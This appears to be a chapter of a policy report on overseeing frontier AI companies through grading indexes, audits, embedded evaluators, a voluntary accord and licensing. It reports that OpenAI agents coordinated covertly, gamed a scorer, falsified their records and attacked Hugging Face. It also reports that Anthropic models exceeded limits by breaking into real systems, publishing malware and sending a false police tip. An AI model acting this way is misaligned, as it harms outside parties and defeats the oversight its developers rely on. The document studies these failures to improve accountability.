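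The graders' own views about risk affect what they ask for. Two members of the Index panel, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have long warned that AI could escape human control, and Krueger called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel of people who thought this danger was remote would probably care less about existential safety. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that SaferAI ranked third with a score of 24%.

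Cohere disagreed with the graders about which risks to include. It left out AI that copies itself because it thought the research on it was immature and often lacked a clear account of how the harm would happen. SaferAI gave Cohere no more than 10% for justifying its omissions. A grader who shared Cohere's doubts might have given a higher mark. But many of the low marks had nothing to do with such disagreements. For example, a company needs someone to check its decisions whether it is worried about extinction or ordinary fraud.

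### Promises kept, broken and rewritten

The Seoul commitments had a real effect, because most of the 12 companies that published frameworks had none before they signed. But Stelling and colleagues named six other signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The Index found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in the summer of 2026, more than two years after the summit. These are among the clearest broken promises, because neither company had published even a weak framework that might arguably have met the commitment.

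xAI did publish a framework, in which it promised to share the results of its safety tests. It then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. An earlier draft of the framework had also included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and when xAI published the final version in August, it had removed them. A draft is not a binding promise, but the case shows how little a threshold is worth if a company can delete it after a model has crossed it.

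Some cases are harder to judge. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later, although it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would report on significant new models. Google could argue that the promise did not yet apply to an experimental release, but the public could already use the model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient. It broke no promise, because it had never committed to a minimum testing time, but testers with only a few days are likely to miss problems.

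Anthropic kept an important promise in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude 4 You* that a company needs to have safeguards in place now if it might need them soon. Anthropic also published a long report on its tests, the *System Card* (2025), when it launched the model. The report's statement that the tests were in line with company policy is Anthropic's own judgement, but the report gave outsiders far more to examine than xAI did with Grok 4.

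The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable. Changing a promise openly is more honest than quietly breaking it, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment pledge, but the public loses the protection in both cases.

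Companies have mostly kept their easier promises, such as publishing a framework or a test report, though they sometimes published even these late or not at all. They have found it much harder to keep promises that could make them fall behind a competitor.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

The Index, which stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, rated OpenAI best at assessing risks, partly because of its work with outside testers. But it recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff used models widely. OpenAI lost control of a test about five weeks after the Index stopped collecting evidence.

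On 8 July OpenAI began a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Flaws in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had shared more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, and about 700 took part. Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

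The agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored their test worked, so that they could fool it. Some recognised that attacking another company was outside their task and joined in anyway. METR's account does not describe any wider plan, but that is not very comforting, because a company might give its agents a badly designed task at any time, and these agents responded to one by organising an attack on an outsider.

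The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of what they had done. They wrongly thought that the scoring program would check how they had got their answers. METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all were minor. This is a serious warning for anyone who oversees agents, because such records are the main way to find out afterwards what an agent did.

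OpenAI reported that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it did not intend to release, and acknowledged that its existing safeguards had failed. The agents had been exchanging messages for more than two days before the attack began. Many of their runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR did not know why.

METR's investigation was a big improvement on the outside testing of GPT-4 in 2023. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

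OpenAI still set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates that METR would examine, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that any removal important to the conclusions was noted in the text. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used AI agents to analyse it, and these were often unreliable. Investigators who need a company's permission to return also have a reason to soften their criticism. METR acknowledged considering that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but it stood by its findings.

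### Anthropic's models reach the real internet

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during three cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copying users' data and deleting records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. A third model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic later reran that case from various points and found that the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

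Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September, after finding that Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the systems were real. Clearer evidence did little to change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

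Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour. The company tried out a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Other new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour. That is encouraging, though Anthropic built them after the incidents and so knew what to look for.

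Anthropic based its July disclosure on a search of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed some tests with internet access. Collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate but had not yet started, helped Anthropic find those tests in August. They included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

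Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training and moved some teams to security work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a system that stops a model and alerts a person when the model tries to escape from a test. In September the company also promised to report regularly on its models' behaviour, and it published another report a month later.

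Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described less severe cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and evaded limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

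The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic had already released. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on 18 July the model was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one of them, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude filled in a form as if it might know something about a killing. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

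Anthropic discovered the false murder tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It took Anthropic 72 days to notice the tip, which its model had sent in July, and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic could have told them sooner, but most of the delay came from not knowing about the tip. In September, when it described its search of hundreds of millions of transcripts, it was still unaware of it.

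In this case the police could confirm that the tip had done little damage and that nobody had broken into their systems. In most of the other cases, the public has only Anthropic's account, because the company did not name the organisations. It said that some had asked not to be named and that naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic did brief the White House and notify the agencies involved. It also took the sensible precaution of turning off internet access in all its internal testing until it could show that its monitoring worked, but only after its models had acted on real websites.

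Outside testers can also make mistakes. Anthropic's partner built the tests in which the four break-ins happened, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anyone who tests a powerful model needs secure computers as well as independence from the company.

### Two resignations

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, but thought that current models posed a low risk. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) describes how David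 Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is especially troubling for people who grade AI companies, because they rely on reports like those he led.

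## Auditing an AI company from the inside

Most people who grade an AI company can read only what it publishes, but an auditor can ask for the evidence behind it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff, and it wrote that none of them believed the model had reached the danger threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic then asked those five what they had meant, and one never directly answered.

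The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand. METR learned about the missing answer and the wording of the options from correspondence with Anthropic.

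METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied mostly on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating any dangerous field of research. METR also pointed out a gap in Anthropic's argument. If AI carried out all the experiments while people only chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously even though the research wasn't fully automated.

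### What an audit needs

An auditor first needs a standard. METR could check whether Anthropic's evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, but no outside body had settled how small the chance of a catastrophe has to be, or what counts as proof. Without such a standard, an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules even if those rules are bad.

An auditor needs competence as much as access. Anthropic gave METR a private supplement to the report and answered its questions. But METR lacked expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so it did not look deeply into Anthropic's argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research.

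An auditor also has to be independent of the company and free to publish. In the spring review, Anthropic could require METR to remove sensitive information and could veto the whole review, but it did neither. Anthropic also let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if nothing had come out. That gave METR some protection, but a company that can veto a review still has influence over a reviewer who wants to publish it. METR said it aimed to limit this control to redactions in future.

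### Two designs from 2023

Three years earlier, in 2023, Jakob Mökander and colleagues had proposed audits of this general kind, divided into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that builds a language model, including how it makes decisions and manages risk. A model audit examines the model itself after pre-training and before release. An application audit examines a product that uses the model, such as a chatbot for hospital patients. The layers support one another. For example, a hospital's auditor can't test everything the underlying model might do and would want to rely on someone else's audit of it.

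The weakness of this design for frontier models is that its model audit starts only after the most expensive part of training, when a thief could already have taken the model. Later that year, Apollo Research proposed a framework that covered more of the process. Its five categories were evaluations of the AI system and audits of training design, security, deployment and governance. A training design audit examines a company's plans for a run, such as the data and the amount of computation, while the company can still change them. Apollo reasoned that harm has a chain of causes, and that an auditor should examine the early ones as well as the finished system.

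Neither design settled how an auditor would get access to a company. The evaluators who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2023 did not have access to the final model.

### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) contains the most detailed design so far for such audits. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as a rigorous outside check in which the auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates how well the developer's systems and practices meet the applicable standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

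An auditor can verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices. For example, an auditor can verify a company's figure for the computation it used to train a model. The auditor would evaluate whether the company protects that model well enough by judging its security measures against the company's own policy, the law and the best practice in the industry. Evaluation is essential because a company could pass every verification by promising very little.

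Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They define a frontier system as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, rather than by a compute threshold. They focus on companies that keep their models' parameters private, because many of the safeguards an auditor would examine do not exist once anyone can download the model.

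They also argue that auditors should audit the company, not just its models. An auditor who tests one model very carefully can still misjudge the danger, because the danger also depends on the computers the model runs on and the people in charge of it. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's products, for instance, would have had no reason to look at the research prototype that was mainly responsible for July's attack on Hugging Face.

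### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor accepts without checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can judge how much confidence to place in a clean result.

At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. The paper describes this as the best auditing that existed in January 2026 and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second level, which the paper wants the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. The third and fourth levels are not yet practical. At these levels, the auditor would directly check progressively more of the remaining assumptions, and at the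 fourth could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

Suppose a company claims that it monitors everything its staff do with an unreleased model. At the first level, an auditor might test the monitor on examples and accept the company's list of where it runs. At the second level, the auditor might also interview engineers and check internal records to see whether the list is complete. At the fourth level, the auditor would have to be confident that the company had not hidden another copy of the model and falsified the records, a standard of proof that few auditors in any industry have to meet.

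The access an auditor gets should depend on the level of the audit. It could include the model's internal workings, the training process, how the company divides up its computing power, records of its decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share. That idea needs more work, since METR found that the AI agents it used at OpenAI in the summer were often unreliable.

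Companies change their models and software all the time, so an audit can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and automatically withdraw a conclusion when one of its conditions fails. Auditors would periodically do a thorough check of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, do a new review after a serious incident, and use software to monitor for changes in between.

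### What the paper takes from other industries

Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers, hired hackers who look for weaknesses, and laboratories that test consumer products. Brundage and colleagues think AI companies could do the same for AI audits under similar terms, although companies often object that they can't let outsiders see their secrets.

Financial auditing also shows what can go wrong when a company picks a lenient auditor, or when an auditor hopes to work for the company one day. To prevent this, the paper recommends standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

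AI auditors also need oversight, and Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to provide it, with government approval of its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that the US Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues observe that strict independent oversight of other technologies often began only after a major disaster, and they hope that oversight of AI can begin before one.

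A careful company that volunteers for an audit pays for it and loses time, while a careless rival can make the same safety claims for free. Brundage and colleagues expect customers, insurers and government buyers to come to prefer audited companies, which would reverse the incentive. This is possible, but the frontier companies have found plenty of customers without audits, so getting the reluctant ones to join would probably take a rule from government or insurers.

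Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or might want to, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, so they have an interest in more audits. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the paper is open about the cost and about how much of the plan nobody yet knows how to do. But the comparison with accounting hides a large difference. Accountants had detailed rules about what a company's books should look like, while there are very few agreed rules about what a safe training run looks like.

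### Anthropic brings evaluators in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favour of slowing frontier AI development. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this immediately, without waiting for other companies.

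Evaluators who work inside a company can catch problems that a test just before release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for having them. Models can be dangerous when the company uses them internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Finally, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a test may be a poor guide to how they behave otherwise. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain, but the events of the summer support at least its points about internal use and procedures.

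Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access to the company's internal tools. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave them desks and company computers, and their access to the tools is about the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff.

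METR can publish what it finds, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto it. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in certain sensitive categories. The two sides agreed on the categories in advance, which is better than giving Anthropic a general right to cut. But if they disagree about whether a passage falls into one of them, Anthropic, the company being examined, makes the final decision.

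Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, a subject METR had said was outside its expertise. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their flaws and testing their safeguards.

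That much money could pay to train many more evaluators than the field has now. It also creates a difficulty, because Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include financial independence from the company they evaluate. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and now has a very large joint project with Anthropic. METR, by contrast, took no payment from Anthropic for its main investigation that autumn, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, as it had with OpenAI's models in the summer.

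Anthropic acknowledged in its Accenture announcement that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should fund them. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, pointed out that access does not make an evaluation good. As EconoTimes reported, she warned that evaluators who use different methods get results that no one can compare. She also said that a weak model with good software around it may beat a strong one. An evaluator who can use a company's internal tools can at least test a model and its software together.

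### What METR found

METR published three reports on Anthropic that autumn. This table sets them beside the spring review:

| Published in 2026 | What METR used | Anthropic's control over the text | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: automated research, February report | Public report, private supplement, answers to questions | Could veto or redact, did neither | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
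| 20 October: misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact, did neither | Risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| 5 November: automated research, August report | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Risk low, but an early warning threshold plausibly crossed |
| 5 November: speed of AI research in October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redacted most of the key evidence | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

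The October review was the first and most limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described it as relatively lightweight because METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic offered deeper access. They read the internal version of a long argument with several lines of defence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if such misalignment existed.

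Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

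This reassurance is worrying because it relies on the models' limited ability, a defence that weakens every time Anthropic improves them. METR's next two reports were about how quickly that was happening.

METR had far more to work with for those reports. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Most of the work also took place before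 Anthropic announced employee-like access, so the November reports are only a partial test of the new arrangement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

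METR then guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. If the causes add together and the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and without it the pace would have been 1.2. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

These estimates are rough. Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models brought the figure down to 1.4. One possible reason for the drop is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the later gains look faster than they were. Most of the tasks in the tests also have clear right answers, and a model may improve at those without becoming much better at choosing what to research. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

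Even so, inside access made a difference. Mowshowitz notes that, from released models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump with the Mythos models. Adding the scores of recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR's other November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the same subject as the spring review. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

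The private report also differed in emphasis from the public one. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was not false, and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the statement would have given readers a calmer impression than the company's own analysis justified, and without METR nobody outside the company would have known.

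### The evidence nobody else could see

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it also published a table of the important evidence showing which parts it could and couldn't discuss.

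Anthropic's reason for the redactions is good, because details of how a company uses AI to speed up its research would be very valuable to competitors, and publishing them could make the race faster. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any evidence about the speed of AI research, including evidence that embarrassed the company. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Since no other expert can see the material, the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is still better than relying on Anthropic's word alone, if METR is independent.

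More people could see the evidence without it being published. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the complete version. Either approach would protect the secrets from competitors much better than publication, and would let someone other than Anthropic decide whether the redactions were fair.

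### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks before METR's new access began, Donald Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name refers to AI in general, since Trump had told government agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

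*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed the accord. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting. The signatories accepted four layers of control over their most advanced AI: internal safety controls, internal audits, external audits, and board oversight.

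This resembles how large companies guard against fraud. Suppose an engineer gives an unreleased model access to the internet when the rules forbid it. The company's controls should block this or raise an alarm. If they don't, its internal auditors should find the gap when they test the controls. The external auditors should notice if the internal ones are careless or under pressure to keep quiet, and the board should hear from both and make the executives act. In SaferAI's 2025 grading, seven of 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, so seriously building all four layers would be a substantial change for many companies.

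But the accord is voluntary and not legally binding, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. It has no enforcer and no penalty for a company that ignores it. Anthropic described the relevant promise as working with independent external "auditors or evaluators", which can be very different things. A company could hire a firm to run a few tests on a finished model and claim to have kept the promise.

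Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since an external audit by a good auditor is more than self-policing, but fair in that the company currently decides whether the auditor is good. Trump also said he planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, and the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Either step could provide the enforcer the accord lacks, but the companies had already promised outside testing at the White House in 2023, and that agreement had no enforcer either.

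### Bank examiners and METR

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, rejected the comparison the same month, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there at any time. Gyges thought the idea was such a weak check that it looked like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

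METR has itself disclosed some of the evidence that it is too close to AI companies. Some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at those companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of their staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks that many at METR would fail a similar test. METR's disclosure is honest, but it doesn't remove the conflict, which is hard to avoid because few people can do this work and most of them know one another.

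METR's record is its best answer to the concern that its reviewers might protect their friends at Anthropic. They called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and in November they reported that Anthropic might have crossed one of its own warning thresholds. But the record can't show what METR might have left out, and bias among friends usually comes from the questions they don't think to ask.

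The complaint about size is stronger. The November investigation took about 27 weeks of one person's time to study one question at one company. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for dangerous incidents that summer and still missed the false murder tip. Six people can't check much of what such a company does, even with AI to help them. They can choose a few important claims and examine those thoroughly, and the company can't be sure which ones they will pick. Even preparing for an audit can be useful, since Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR.

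The comparison with banks fails on authority. In the United States, government examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work full time on the largest banks. A bank can't refuse them entry or decide which of its records they may read. The agencies can order a bank to change its practices, fine it and remove its executives. METR has none of these powers. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Anthropic could still decide whether to accept that conclusion and what to do about it.

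METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it publishes its conclusions, whereas examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, so depositors can't read them. Legal power also does not guarantee good supervision. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its own supervisors had noticed some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to get them fixed.

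The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its income from fees on the banks it supervises. The banks don't control the fee rules and can't withhold payment over a report they dislike. A similar levy on AI companies could pay for evaluators without making the evaluators depend on any one company's goodwill.

Anthropic has written that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility and that evaluators make its conduct easier to verify, which METR has already done to some extent. It has not claimed that METR replaces a regulator. Gyges's accusation that the plan is meant to sabotage oversight therefore seems unfair. But Amodei promised more than Anthropic has delivered by comparing evaluators to bank examiners, who do not work at the bank's invitation. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators,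 including their funding, access and independence. To match Amodei's comparison, the proposal would have to give evaluators a right to stay that Anthropic could not withdraw, and give someone the power to act on what they find.

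## Licensing: official permission before training or release

Unlike METR, a licensing authority could stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. It could also attach conditions to its permission, send inspectors and withdraw the permission later. A company might need permission to train a frontier model, permission to release it, or a separate licence for each.

### How a licence would work

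Suppose a law requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and a company plans one of 5 × 10^26. There is no model to test yet, so the company's application might include forecasts based on smaller models, its protection against theft, the tests it will run during training and the results that would make it stop.

The authority could approve the whole run or only part of it. For example, it might let the company train up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and decide about the rest after evaluators had tested the model. The company would reach that point after about 58 days on 100,000 chips as fast as those Meta used for Llama 3.1, and the whole run would take about 145 days. During the run, inspectors could compare the cluster's records with the plan, test checkpoints and look at how staff were using the unfinished model. The licence would lapse when the run reached its limit, or earlier if the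 company changed its plan or had a serious accident.

For a release licence, the authority would judge a finished model. The company would show what the model can do with and without safeguards, and explain how it plans to limit misuse. The authority could withdraw the licence if somebody found an easy way around the safeguards, or if the company made the model much more capable. But withdrawing the licence would not recover the model's parameters once the company had published them.

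A release licence mainly protects people from what the public might do with a model, while a training licence can also cover the risks of theft and internal use that arise before release.

### The 2023 proposals

Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that the government might require licences and tests for both the development and the release of models above some threshold of capability. When a senator asked him what rules he would write, he proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape.

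Altman's proposal covered training, but a capability threshold is an awkward basis for a training licence because the agency would have to forecast the model's capabilities or use a proxy such as training compute.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, summarised a longer white paper that they had written with many co-authors. It argued that companies' own rules would probably not be enough, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, nobody can reliably make a model safe to deploy, and far more people can afford to misuse a stolen or published model than to train one. It called for governments to set safety standards, get information about frontier development and make companies comply, for example by requiring a licence for the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models.

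Under the minimum standards proposed by Anderljung and colleagues, a company would assess its model's risks, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to deploy it, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards. These standards include little oversight of a run in progress. The risk assessment could come too late to prevent theft, and its results would mostly affect deployment. Anderljung and colleagues described the standards as preliminary, added that strong cybersecurity would probably also be appropriate, and left open whether a licensing system was "warranted and feasible right now". Later in 2023, Anderljung, Smith and others went further in a paper on outside scrutiny, calling for tests at intervals during training.

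Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman's testimony. In September they published their own framework. They wanted an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or AI for sensitive uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to manage their risks, test models before deployment, keep control of their data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.

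These proposals differ in how they would treat a company that trains a powerful model but never sells it. Altman's agency would have to approve the project. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would license the company, but it did not call for a separate decision on each run, and its tests came before deployment. Under the white paper, the company would need permission only if the government chose to license development as well.

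Members of Congress have since returned to the idea. A bill introduced before 2025 would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill for government testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up tests for dangers such as loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Neither bill has become law.

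### Would licensing protect the big companies?

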